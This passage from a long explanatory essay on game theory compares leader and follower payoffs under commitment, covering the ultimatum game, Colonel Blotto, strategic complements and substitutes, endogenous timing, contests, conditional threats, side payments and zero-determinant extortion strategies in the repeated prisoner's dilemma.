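When the provider switches from the pure commitment to the mixed one, he gains 1/2 and the customer loses 1. Her share of the surplus falls from half to nothing, and the total surplus shrinks by a quarter. The provider has no reason to avoid this reduction because the customer bears all of it.

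The exchange can be much more lopsided than this. In the game from Leonardos and Melolidakis, a pure commitment to Down would give both players 9. If the leader instead commits to playing Up a third of the time, the leader gains 1/3 and the follower loses 2⅔. The follower still gets well above her Nash payoff of 3, so comparing her payoff only with the Nash payoff would not show this loss.

The customer keeps some of the surplus if the provider stays back from the border, as a cautious leader should. At *p* = 0.6, the provider gets 2.4 and the customer gets 1.2. Her gain of 0.2 is one eighth of the surplus. She gets it because he doubts that she will calculate correctly, and a provider who knew her better would offer her less.

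### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, the leader's advantage is as large as it can be. A proposer offers a responder a whole number of dollars out of a sum, say 100 dollars. If she accepts, they divide the money as he proposed, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Her next-best reply is to refuse, which gives her 0 whatever he offers, and her security payoff is also 0.

In a simultaneous version of the game, the responder names the smallest offer she will accept before she sees the proposer's offer. Every division of the money is then a Nash equilibrium, so her Nash payoff can be anything from 0 to 100. For example, if she insists on 40 and he offers 40, he would get nothing by offering less and has no reason to offer more, and she cannot gain by changing her demand.

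When she sees the offer first, her demand of 40 is no longer credible. If she is offered 1, her only alternative is nothing, so a responder who cares only about her own money accepts. The proposer knows this, so he offers 0 if she would accept it, since she is indifferent at 0, and 1 if she would not. In equilibrium she gets at most 1% of the surplus. If the sum were infinitely divisible, the only equilibrium offer would be 0, because the proposer could improve on any positive offer by halving it.

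This prediction assumes that the responder chooses whichever reply earns the most money, but in experiments people often refuse low offers.

By moving second, the responder loses 39 or 40 dollars relative to the equilibrium in which she insisted on 40, but nothing relative to the one in which she would accept anything. Unlike in the quality game, the total is the same in both cases, because every dollar the proposer withholds from her goes to him.

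### From pure conflict to common interest

In a zero-sum game, where the players' interests are completely opposed, a leader who can commit to mixed strategies neither hurts nor helps the follower. By the minimax theorem, her Nash payoff equals her security payoff, so she already gets the least he can hold her to. If he can commit only to pure strategies, she may gain, as in matching pennies.

Leadership can also give the follower the highest payoff in the game. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. Each gets 2 if they meet at the better café, 1 if they meet at the other, and 0 if they miss each other. If they choose simultaneously, they may meet at either café, or both may randomise and expect only 2/3 each. If one commits first, that friend chooses the better café, and the other follows and gets 2.

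In the café game, the leader could randomise to hold the follower to her security payoff of 2/3, well below the 2 she gets in the best equilibrium. He has no reason to, because he would suffer as well. In a zero-sum game, he would gain by lowering her payoff, but he can't push it below her Nash payoff because that is already her security payoff. A follower can fall below her Nash payoff only where interests partly align, because only there can the leader both push her below it and gain by doing so.

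However, a follower whose interests only partly align with the leader's does not necessarily lose. The travellers' interests align only partly, yet both do far better with a leader. In the game with three actions, the outcome depends on how much High lowers the other player's payoff. The danger to the follower therefore does not simply rise to a peak in the middle of the alignment scale.

### A contest in which both sides gain

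Even in a contest over fixed prizes, leadership can help the follower if the two sides value the prizes differently. In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide their budgets among several battlefields. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which each player wins a share of a battlefield equal to their share of the spending there. A large firm that fixes its advertising budget across several markets before smaller rivals respond is similar to the leader.

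Their example has two battlefields. The leader values the first at 1 and the second at 5, while the follower values them at 1 and 0.5. The follower's budget is 1, and the leader's is 2 in one case and 0.5 in the other.

| Leader's budget | Order of choice | Leader spends (first, second) | Follower spends (first, second) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | simultaneous | 0.667, 1.333 | 0.833, 0.167 | 4.889 | 0.611 |
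| 2 | leader first | 0.543, 1.457 | 0.847, 0.153 | 4.915 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | simultaneous | 0.025, 0.475 | 0.340, 0.660 | 2.161 | 1.223 |
| 0.5 | leader first | 0.136, 0.364 | 0.559, 0.441 | 2.458 | 1.079 |

The richer leader commits to concentrating on the second battlefield, which he values far more. That leaves more of the first battlefield to the follower, who prefers it. Her payoff rises by about 7.5%, while his rises by only about 0.5%.

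The poorer leader does the opposite. He moves some of his budget to the first battlefield, where he had been spending almost nothing. She has to defend the prize she values most, so she withdraws a third of her spending from the second battlefield, the one he really wants. His payoff rises by about 14% and hers falls by about 12%.

At some budget between these two, leadership makes no difference to either player. Liu and colleagues prove that it makes no difference at any budget if the players value the battlefields in the same proportions. The contest is then zero-sum except for the units of payoff, because each battlefield is worth the same fraction of the total prize to both players. They have not yet established how large the follower's gain or loss can be relative to her Nash payoff.

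## When does moving second help, and when does it hurt?

Like the budgets in the Blotto contest, a firm's output, its price, and the effort someone puts into winning a prize are amounts rather than actions from a short list. When each player picks one number from an interval, we can usually tell whether leadership helps the follower by asking whether a higher choice by one player helps or harms the other, and whether the follower's best reply to a higher choice is to go higher or lower.

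Economists call the choices strategic complements for a player if her best reply rises when the other player chooses more, and strategic substitutes if it falls. When one petrol station raises its price, the station across the road usually does best to charge more too, so their prices are complements. If one of two quarries doubles its output of gravel, the price drops and the other quarry does best to dig less, so their outputs are substitutes.

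### The sign rule

Let *x* be the leader's choice and *y* the follower's. At a Nash equilibrium, the leader cannot gain by changing *x* while *y* stays the same. Once he can commit, *y* responds to *x*. A small increase in *x* then changes his payoff only through her reply, and the change has the sign of

(effect of her choice on him) × (slope of her best reply).

The leader commits to more than his Nash choice if this is positive, and to less if it is negative, so that the follower's reply moves in his favour.

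The same is true of large shifts. Suppose the leader likes *y* to be high. He earns at least his Nash payoff by leading. That payoff is at least what his commitment would earn if the follower stayed at her Nash choice, because his Nash choice is his best reply to hers. So, given his commitment, he does at least as well with her actual reply as with her Nash choice, which means her reply is at least as high.

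The follower feels the leader's shift directly, and she also adjusts *y*. For a small shift, the adjustment makes almost no difference to her payoff, because she was already at her best *y*. What remains is the direct effect, so her gain or loss has the sign of

(effect of her choice on him) × (slope of her best reply) × (effect of his choice on her).

When each player's choice affects the other in the same direction, the product of the two effects is positive, so whether the follower gains or loses depends only on the slope of her own best reply. She gains if it slopes upward (strategic complements) and loses if it slopes downward (strategic substitutes). The slope of the leader's best reply doesn't matter because he has given up the chance to reply.

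Esther Gal-Or's *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985) showed that, when players are identical, the follower earns more than the leader if best replies slope upwards and less if they slope downwards. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, extend the analysis to players who differ and to best replies that rise over one range and fall over another. If each game has a single equilibrium and the leader's payoff has a single peak, only the slopes at the Nash equilibrium matter. They draw on a classification of social dilemmas that includes these four standard cases.

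| What the players choose | Effect of a higher choice on the other player | The other's best reply | The follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the same good | harm | falls | loses |
| Prices of competing goods | help | rises | gains |
| Contributions to a shared good | help | falls | loses |
| Arms spending by enemies | harm | rises | gains |

When two people pay for a shared good, the leader commits to a small contribution and the follower makes up some of the difference. In an arms race, the leader commits to spending less, so the follower needs fewer weapons and both save money. *Moral Geometry* (2026) derives the same pattern for strategic complements, where the leader goes above his Nash choice if the other player's action helps him and below it if the action harms him.

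When firms sell competing goods, the follower gains if they set prices and loses if they set quantities. Textbooks often state this rule without limiting it to competing goods. But if one firm sells printers and another sells the ink, a higher price for either product harms the other firm and gives it a reason to charge less. The follower then loses, even though both firms set prices.

### One game worked both ways

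A single formula covers both cases. Let each player's payoff be

*x*(1 − *x* − *ty*),

where *x* is the player's own choice, *y* is the other's, and *t* measures how strongly the other's choice matters. The best reply to *y* is (1 − *ty*)/2, and a player who gives a best reply gets the square of her own choice.

When *t* = 1, the game describes two firms that produce the same good at no cost and sell it at a price of 1 minus their total output. With simultaneous choice, each produces 1/3 and gets 1/9. A leader who commits to *x* knows that the follower will produce (1 − *x*)/2, so he gets *x*(1 − *x*)/2. His best choice is *x* = 1/2, which gives him 1/8. The follower then produces 1/4 and gets 1/16.

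The leader gains 1/72 and the follower loses 7/144, 3.5 times as much. Their joint payoff falls from 2/9 to 3/16, so the firms have no joint gain to divide. Buyers benefit because the price drops from 1/3 to 1/4.

When *t* = −1, a higher choice by one player helps the other, as with prices of competing goods. Suppose each player can choose any number from 0 to 3. If they choose simultaneously, each chooses 1 and gets a payoff of 1. A leader who commits to *x* gets *x*(3 − *x*)/2, so he does best by choosing 3/2, which gives him 9/8. The follower replies with 5/4 and gets 25/16.

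Relative to the Nash payoffs, the leader gains 1/8 and the follower gains 9/16, so the follower takes 9/11, or 82%, of the 11/16 surplus. In price terms, the leader raises prices for both firms' customers, and the follower undercuts him and wins some of his customers.

The leader's commitment has to be binding in both versions, because once the follower has replied, the leader would rather cut his output from 1/2 to 3/8 in the first and his price from 3/2 to 9/8 in the second. A mixed strategy would not help him in this game, because the follower would respond only to the average of his choices and his payoff would fall by their variance.

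Other values of *t* show how unevenly leadership affects the two players.

| *t* | Nash payoff | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Her change for each unit he gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1111 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | −3.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.1600 | 0.1607 | 0.1543 | −7.9 |
| −1/2 | 0.4444 | 0.4464 | 0.4605 | +8.1 |
| −1 | 1.0000 | 1.1250 | 1.5625 | +4.5 |

As *t* approaches zero, the leader's gain shrinks in proportion to *t*⁴, but the follower's gain or loss shrinks only in proportion to |*t*|³. To influence the follower, the leader has to move away from the choice that would otherwise suit him best, and this offsets part of his gain but none of hers. At *t* = −1/2 she takes 89% of the surplus, though the surplus is much smaller. So in games like this one, the leader's commitment affects the follower's payoff more than his own.

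### When the effects differ in sign or change sign

The rule reverses when one player's choice helps the other but the other's choice harms the first. In that case, the follower gains under strategic substitutes and loses under strategic complements. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi mention one such case, in which one firm sets a price and its competitor sets a quantity. A higher price helps the competitor, while higher output by the competitor harms the firm that sets the price.

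A brand and a copycat make a simpler example. The brand's advertising, *x*, also helps to sell the copies, while the copycat's output, *y*, takes customers from the brand. The brand's payoff is *x*(1 − *x* − *y*) and the copycat's is *y*(1 − *y* + *x*).

| Order of choice | Advertising | Copies | Brand's payoff | Copycat's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simultaneous | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.040 | 0.360 |
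| brand first | 0.167 | 0.583 | 0.042 | 0.340 |
| copycat first | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.375 |

If the brand leads, it advertises less to shrink the market for copies, which hurts the copycat. If the copycat leads, it holds back so that the brand will advertise more, and both do better than if they chose simultaneously. The brand prefers to follow and the copycat prefers to lead, so they agree on who should go first.

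The rule is less reliable if increasing the leader's action helps the follower at some levels and hurts at others. Amir (1995), in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, shows by counterexample that steadily rising or falling best replies are not enough to predict who will move first. Each player's payoff must also rise or fall steadily with the other's action.

Moving second can hurt the follower even when the choices are strategic complements and each player would welcome a slightly higher choice by the other. Suppose that in the worked game *t* = −1 and the follower's payoff is reduced by 4(*x* − 1)², where *x* is the leader's choice. This term does not depend on *y*, so her best replies and the Nash equilibrium are the same as before, and a small increase in *x* above 1 still helps her. But the leader still commits to 3/2, where the extra term subtracts 1 from her payoff. She gets 9/16,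 compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium.

### Why the follower's payoff never lands in between

In both versions of the worked game, the follower's payoff is either below the Nash payoff or above the leader's payoff. Von Stengel proves that this must happen in a broad class of symmetric games.

The theorem concerns two players in interchangeable positions who choose from the same interval. It assumes that every choice has one best reply, which varies continuously with that choice, and that the simultaneous game has only one symmetric equilibrium, in which both choose *n*. It also assumes that, as the leader's choice increases, the follower's payoff from her best reply either rises over the whole interval or falls over the whole interval. Under these assumptions, a follower who gives her best reply gets either more than the leader or less than her Nash payoff, unless the leader commits to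 *n*, in which case both players get their Nash payoffs.

To prove this, suppose that *B* rises. (If it falls, we can reverse the scale on which both players choose.) If the leader commits to some *x* below *n*, the follower gets *B*(*x*), which is less than her Nash payoff, *B*(*n*), so she is worse off than under simultaneous play.

If he commits to some *x* above *n*, her best reply *y* is less than *x*. On a graph with his choice on the horizontal axis and hers on the vertical axis, her best reply is a curve, and the two choices are equal along the diagonal. Any point where the curve meets the diagonal is a symmetric equilibrium, and *n* is the only one, so they meet only at *n*. At the right end of the interval the curve cannot be above the diagonal, because she has no higher choice available. It must therefore lie below the diagonal everywhere to the right of *n*.

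The leader gets whatever *x* earns against *y*. Since *x* may not be his best reply to *y*, he gets at most *B*(*y*), the payoff a best reply would earn. And because *y* is less than *x* and *B* rises, *B*(*y*) is less than *B*(*x*), which is what the follower gets. So

leader's payoff ≤ *B*(*y*) < *B*(*x*) = follower's payoff.

In the worked game with *t* = −1, *x* is 1.5 and *y* is 1.25. The leader gets 1.125, *B*(1.25) is about 1.266, and the follower gets 1.5625.

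The proof does not require best replies to slope in one direction, so the theorem also covers games in which they rise and then fall. It does require the other assumptions, including that players choose from an interval. That assumption fails in the three-action game of the previous section, where the follower's payoff can lie between her Nash payoff and the leader's.

In *Endogenous price leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens (2004) give a more intuitive argument for why the follower earns more than the leader when two identical firms compete on price. If the follower matched the leader's price, both would earn the same profit. The follower earns more than that by charging slightly less, which draws some customers away from the leader and reduces the leader's profit below that level.

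Two identical players cannot both be content with their roles unless leadership makes no difference. If the follower gets more than the leader, each player wants the other to go first. If the follower gets less than her Nash payoff, each wants to go first, because the leader gets at least that much. Von Stengel suggests that this makes it hard for the players to settle the order of moves themselves.

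### Who would choose to lead?

Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky proposed two ways to model how players choose their roles in *Endogenous timing in duopoly games* (1990). In the first, the players simultaneously announce whether they will move early or late, and then keep to that choice. They play the simultaneous game if both choose the same time, and otherwise the one who moves early leads.

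In the worked game with *t* = 1, moving early is always better. A player who moves early earns 1/9 instead of 1/16 if the other player also moves early, and 1/8 instead of 1/9 if the other moves late. Both therefore move early, so neither becomes the leader.

With *t* = −1, a player who expects the other to move early should wait and get 25/16 instead of 1. One who expects the other to wait should move early and get 9/8 instead of 1. Either player may end up leading, but each would rather follow. There is also an equilibrium in which each moves early with probability 2/11. Both then wait about two thirds of the time, so they usually play the simultaneous game and forgo the gains from leadership. *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019) reports a laboratory experiment on price-setting in which both firms waiting was also the most common outcome.

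In this timing game, no player follows if doing so gives her less than her Nash payoff, because when she expects the other to move early, she can announce the same and get that payoff. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi conclude that a leader emerges only if at least one of the players gains by following. A follower who does worse than her Nash payoff must therefore have been unable to commit as early as the leader, or too slow to do so.

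In Hamilton and Slutsky's other model, a player can move early only by choosing an actual output or price, without knowing whether the other is doing the same. A player who waits sees any early choice before replying. Here a follower can end up with less than her Nash payoff. If she expects the leader to produce 1/2, moving early would not restore that payoff, because she would still face an output of 1/2, and her best reply is 1/4 whether she moves early or waits.

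With *t* = 1, and with early choices restricted to the leader's output of 1/2, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Firm 2: commit to 1/2 | Firm 2: wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: commit to 1/2** | 0, 0 | 1/8, 1/16 |
| **Firm 1: wait** | 1/16, 1/8 | 1/9, 1/9 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one firm commits and the other waits. If both commit, they produce so much that the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. A couple runs the same risk if each buys a ticket to their own favourite event. *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) found that leader-follower outcomes were extremely rare in the laboratory.

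### When one firm has lower costs

A difference between the players can determine who leads. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, study this second timing model for two firms that set quantities, one with lower costs. They assume that the firms settle on the less risky of the two equilibria, as judged by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's risk dominance criterion.

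The criterion is easy to apply when each firm has only two actions. For each equilibrium, one calculates how much each firm would lose by departing from it alone and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is less risky. If the price is 1 minus total output, one firm has no costs, and the other pays 0.1 per unit, the product is about 53% larger when the low-cost firm leads. That firm has more to gain by committing and less to lose if both commit. Van Damme and Hurkens confirm, with a much longer calculation, that the low-cost firm also leads when the firms can commit to any output.

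The more efficient firm leads whether leading or following is the better role, so the weaker firm gets the better role in markets where following is better. Van Damme and Hurkens find this for firms that set prices. Both firms would rather follow, but the high-cost firm gains more from following and holds out longer. The simple calculation with two actions for each firm would point to the wrong leader here, because it leaves out most of the prices the firms might commit to.

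The formulas can be used to compare a small cost difference with a large one. In the following example, each firm's sales are 1 minus its own price plus 0.9 times the other firm's price, and the low-cost firm has no costs.

| Unit cost of the high-cost firm | Firm | Simultaneous | Leads | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | high-cost | 0.522 | 0.558 | 0.780 |
| 0.5 | low-cost | 1.103 | 1.179 | 1.348 |
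| 2 | high-cost | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.151 |
| 2 | low-cost | 2.171 | 2.320 | 2.245 |

With a cost of 0.5, both firms prefer to follow, as identical firms would. The high-cost firm gains 0.222 by following instead of leading, and the low-cost firm gains 0.169. Their total profit is higher when the low-cost firm leads.

When the cost is 2, the low-cost firm would rather lead. Its rival is so weak that the low-cost firm has little to gain by undercutting it and does better by setting the price to which the rival must respond. The high-cost firm still prefers to follow, which gives it more than five times its Nash payoff, so the firms agree on who should lead. The low-cost firm's payoff from following, 2.245, is between its Nash payoff and its payoff from leading. Von Stengel's theorem rules out this ordering for identical firms.

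*Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* (Amir and Stepanova, 2006) shows that the pattern does not depend on a specific demand formula. A firm with a large enough cost advantage prefers leading to following. In the linear version of the model, the low-cost firm always ends up leading, even if it would have preferred to follow.

The result depends on the firms' costs. These models assume that each unit costs a firm the same amount to produce. Tasnádi (2003), in *Endogenous timing of moves in an asymmetric price-setting duopoly*, instead assumes that each extra unit costs more than the last and that the firms' costs are very unequal. The less efficient firm then moves first, and the more efficient one follows with a higher price.

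Adding firms can remove the benefit of going first. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) considers firms that move one after another, each run by a manager whose incentives the owner can set. With three or more firms, every firm, including the first, earns less than a firm does when all move at once.

### Contests in which both sides prefer the same order

In a contest, such as lobbying, a lawsuit or a war, players spend effort to win a prize and can't recover that effort whether they win or lose. More effort by one side always harms the other, so the sign rule depends only on the slope of the follower's best reply, which can differ between the two sides. Avinash Dixit showed in 1987 that the favourite, who wins more than half the time in the Nash equilibrium, responds to extra effort from the other side by increasing effort, while the underdog responds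 by reducing it.

Suppose each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and the prize is worth 2 to the stronger player and 1 to the weaker one.

| Order of choice | Weaker player's effort | Stronger player's effort | Weaker player's payoff | Stronger player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simultaneous | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 8/9 |
| weaker player first | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 9/8 |
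| stronger player first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the weaker player leads, it commits to less effort, knowing that the stronger player will then reduce its effort too. Both save effort, and the prize goes more often to the player who values it more. If the stronger player leads, it commits to so much effort that the weaker player gives up. The stronger player does better this way than in simultaneous play, but not as well as it would by following.

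Both therefore do best when the weaker player leads. That order raises their combined payoff by 1/4 over the Nash payoffs, and the stronger player, who follows, gets 17/18 of the gain. The weaker player gains only 1/72 but agrees to lead because the alternatives are worse.

Kyung Hwan Baik and Jason Shogren (1992) and Wolfgang Leininger (1993) independently found that if the two sides can choose when to move, the underdog moves first and the favourite second. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) notes that total spending is then lower than in the simultaneous contest, as it is here, where it falls from 2/3 to 1/2. *Equilibrium in the Canonical Stackelberg Triopoly via Response Functions* (2026) describes a similar result by Kai Konrad and Leininger for more than two contestants. If the highest effort always wins, the strongest contestant may choose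 to move late.

If the two sides are equally strong, having a leader makes no difference in the basic contest. Best replies are flat at the Nash equilibrium, so a small change in the leader's effort would not change the follower's effort, and the leader has no reason to make one. This is the exceptional case in von Stengel's theorem.

These results assume that the prize is fixed, but a war over farmland may ruin the crops, and a lawsuit between business partners may damage the firm they are fighting over. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi's *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models* (2010) lets effort shrink the prize, so each side's effort also reduces what the other can win. Equally strong players then usually do have a reason to commit, and in an uneven contest the favourite may lead. The players may also choose to move simultaneously. If one side does emerge as leader, it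 still commits to less effort than in the Nash equilibrium, and no other order of moves would be better for both.

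## How much more can a leader take with threats, payments or repeated play?

In the contests and markets above, the leader fixes what he will do and the follower adjusts to it. Many other commitments depend on what the follower does. An employer promises a bonus for finished work, and a kidnapper promises to free a hostage in return for a ransom. Conditional commitments like these let the leader attach a different consequence to each of the follower's replies, so he can often take much more.

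### A promise in the prisoner's dilemma

Plain leadership achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects.

| | Follower: cooperate | Follower: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Leader: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the follower earns more by defecting whatever the leader does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. She therefore defects against any strategy he fixes in advance, pure or mixed. His best commitment is to defect too, so both get their Nash payoff of 1.

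Now suppose his action can depend on hers. He promises to cooperate with probability *q* if she cooperates, and he threatens to defect if she defects. She gets 3*q* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates if *q* is at least 1/3. His payoff is then 3*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 2*q*, which rises as *q* falls, so he chooses *q* = 1/3. He gets 13/3, while she still gets 1.

The leader gets the whole gain because his threat limits the follower to a payoff of 1 if she refuses, and his promise only has to match that. He loses nothing by making the threat, since she never gives him a reason to carry it out.

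The joint payoff is 16/3, compared with 6 if both cooperated. The leader defects against a cooperating follower two thirds of the time, and each defection gains him 2 and loses her 3, lowering the joint payoff by 1. He has no other way to take payoff from her. If she could pay him, he would always cooperate in return for her cooperation and a payment of 2. He would then get 5, she would still get 1, and the joint payoff would be 6.

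The follower does much better if the leader can promise only a definite action. His best rule is then to cooperate if she does and defect if she doesn't, which gives each of them 3. Adding the lottery raises his payoff by 4/3 and lowers hers by 2. The customer in the quality game similarly loses when the provider starts to randomise.

In either version, the leader commits first but acts after the follower, or at least makes his action depend on hers. Once she has cooperated, he would prefer to defect with certainty, so he must be bound to his promise as firmly as to his threat.

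### Threats in other games

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, work out the general theory for conditional commitments to pure actions. In a two-player game, the leader can find his best commitment by going through the outcomes from his favourite down. For each outcome, he promises to do his part if the follower does hers, and threatens to answer each of her other actions with the response that would hurt her most. He stops at the first outcome that is at least as good for her as everything he threatens.

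One of their examples shows how much this can add. The leader again chooses the row.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Up is always better for the leader, so when the players choose simultaneously, they play Up and Left. The leader would prefer Up and Right. He gets it by committing to play Down if the follower plays Left and Up if she plays Right. She then gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so she plays Right.

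| What the leader can commit to | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, or a pure action | 2 | 2 |
| a mixed strategy | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| a conditional response | 3 | 1 |

The follower's payoff in the last row is below her security payoff of 1.5. Against an unconditional commitment, she can guarantee 1.5 by tossing a coin between Left and Right. This works only if the leader has to act without knowing how the coin landed. Here his response depends on the action she takes, so she can guarantee only 1, the most that any single action secures. Followers can therefore get less than their security payoff when the leader can respond to their actions, which cannot happen under ordinary leadership.

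Conditional commitments also turn some losing positions into winning ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who has to name his move in advance always loses. If he can instead commit to paper against rock, scissors against paper and rock against scissors, he always wins. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in every two-player game, a player who makes conditional commitments does at least as well by committing first as by committing second.

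They assume a fixed order because conditional commitments can contradict each other. If one player commits to copying the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both.

With three players, committing earlier can hurt. One example is essentially the battle of the sexes with a third player, a friend who wants the same outcome as the boxing fan but has no useful threat. They all end up at the ballet if the friend commits first and the ballet fan second, but at the boxing if the boxing fan commits first. The friend does better to go last and let the boxing fan, who has the stronger threat, go first.

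Threats need not make the outcome inefficient. Harrenstein and colleagues show that there is always an optimal set of conditional commitments that leads to an outcome nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. The lottery in the prisoner's dilemma also meets this standard. It gives the players 13/3 and 1, and although the total is below 6, no other outcome gives both players more.

### Promises to pay

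A leader can also change the follower's reply by paying for it. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and to a list of payments that depend on the outcome. Examples include a government that sets regulations and subsidies, and a company that sets policies and pay scales. Payments go only from leader to follower, and each unit the leader pays is worth one unit to the follower.

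To bring about a particular reply, he has to pay

(her best payoff against his strategy) − (her payoff from the reply he wants).

The payment exactly covers the follower's loss, so she ends up with what she would have got by ignoring the offer. Once the leader's strategy is fixed, he keeps everything the payment adds to the joint payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader's best plan is to defect and pay the follower 1 if she cooperates. She then gets 1 whether she cooperates or defects. He gets 5 − 1 = 4, slightly less than with the threat and the lottery. If he cooperated, he would have to pay her 2 to stop her from defecting, which would leave him with only 1.

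Payments can still help or hurt the follower by changing which strategy the leader chooses. In von Stengel and Zamir's three-action game, the leader plays High half the time to make the follower choose Middle, and she loses *d* each time he plays High. With payments, he can always play Low and pay her 1 for choosing Middle. His payoff rises from 5/2 to 3, and she gets her Nash payoff of 2 for any *d* ≥ 0. Her payoff rises from 3/2 to 2 at *d* = 3, but falls from 3 to 2 at *d* = 0, where she had benefited from his playing High.

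Combining payments with a mixed strategy can be worse for her than either alone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give this example.

| | Follower: Left | Follower: Middle | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Top** | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| **Leader: Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Middle, where the leader gets 0 and the follower gets 2. The leader can gain only if the follower plays Left. If he always plays Bottom, he has to pay her 2 to play Left, which uses up everything he would earn. Without payments, she prefers Right to Left unless he always plays Top, in which case he gets −1.

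He can do better by playing Top a third of the time and promising to pay her 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. The chance of Top makes Middle risky for her, so Middle and Right are now both worth only 2/3 to her. Left is also worth 2/3, because she gets the payment of 1 two thirds of the time. She plays Left, and he gets −1 × 1/3 + (2 − 1) × 2/3 = 1/3.

| | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
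| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed strategy and payment | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The follower receives money and still loses 4/3, four times what the leader gains. The leader uses Top to reduce the payment she needs to cooperate, which halves their joint payoff.

With a third player, a promise to pay can serve as a threat. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study games in which players commit one after another to pure actions and payments. They show that the leader does best to promise the third player a huge sum to hurt the second player if the second player disobeys. The second player obeys, so the leader never has to pay.

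### Threats spread over many rounds

When the same two players meet repeatedly, the leader can punish the follower in later rounds for what she does now. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2022) consider a leader who commits at the start to a rule for the whole series in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*. The leader's move in each round can depend on all earlier play, and the follower chooses her best reply to the rule.

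Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times. Following the method of Collina and colleagues, the leader could announce this plan.

| Rounds | Leader | Follower | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–67 | defects | cooperates | 335 | 0 |
| 68–99 | cooperates | cooperates | 96 | 96 |
| 100 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| All | | | 431 | 101 |

If she ever departs from the plan, he defects in every remaining round. She would get 100 by defecting throughout, so she does slightly better by following the plan. He averages 4.31 per round and she averages 1.01. As the number of rounds grows, their averages approach 13/3 and 1, the same as with the one-shot promise.

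The leader has to put the follower's bad rounds before her good ones, because otherwise she would enjoy the good rounds and then refuse to play the bad ones. He lets her defect in the last round because he would have no later round to punish her in.

Within each round the players still choose simultaneously, so the follower can protect herself by randomising. The leader must therefore leave her at least her security payoff on average. Collina and colleagues show that he can get arbitrarily close to the highest average payoff that meets this condition. In the game with Up and Down, repetition gives him 2.5 and her 1.5, the same as a mixed strategy gives in a single round. He can't reach the 3 he would get by responding directly to her action.

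### Fixing the ratio of the gains

A leader can extort a follower with a much simpler rule. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe strategies that look back only one round and still fix how the two players divide the surplus. With payoffs averaged over a long game, these strategies enforce the equation

leader's payoff − 1 = χ × (follower's payoff − 1).

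The baseline of 1 is the payoff when both defect. Once the leader chooses the extortion factor χ, the equation holds whatever the follower does.

To enforce a ratio of 3, he can calculate a balance after each round by subtracting three times her surplus from his. If he has just cooperated, he cooperates in the next round with a probability of 1 plus 1/26 of the balance. If he has just defected, the probability is 1/26 of the balance.

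| Last round | Balance | Leader's next chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 11/13 |
| only the leader cooperated | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1/2 |
| only the follower cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26 |
| both defected | 0 | 0 |

Under the rule, he cooperates less after rounds in which she got more than a third of his surplus, and more after rounds in which she got less.

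The ratio holds because the leader's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. Over a long game, the difference between his action in each round, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and his chance of cooperating in the next must therefore average zero. The rule sets this difference at 1/26 of the balance, so the balance must average zero too, which is the equation. Press and Dyson prove this by making a determinant equal zero, so they call these zero-determinant strategies. The argument doesn't depend on the follower's strategy, so she cannot escape the ratio by remembering more rounds or by changing her behaviour quickly.

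The follower can raise her own payoff only by raising the leader's surplus three times as much, and she does best by always cooperating. He then cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. She gets 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91, and he gets 41/11, or about 3.73. Their surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 10/11 and 30/11, so she gets a quarter of the total surplus. If she always defects, he soon defects for good and both average 1.

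| Ratio χ | Leader cooperates | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Follower's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1/2 |
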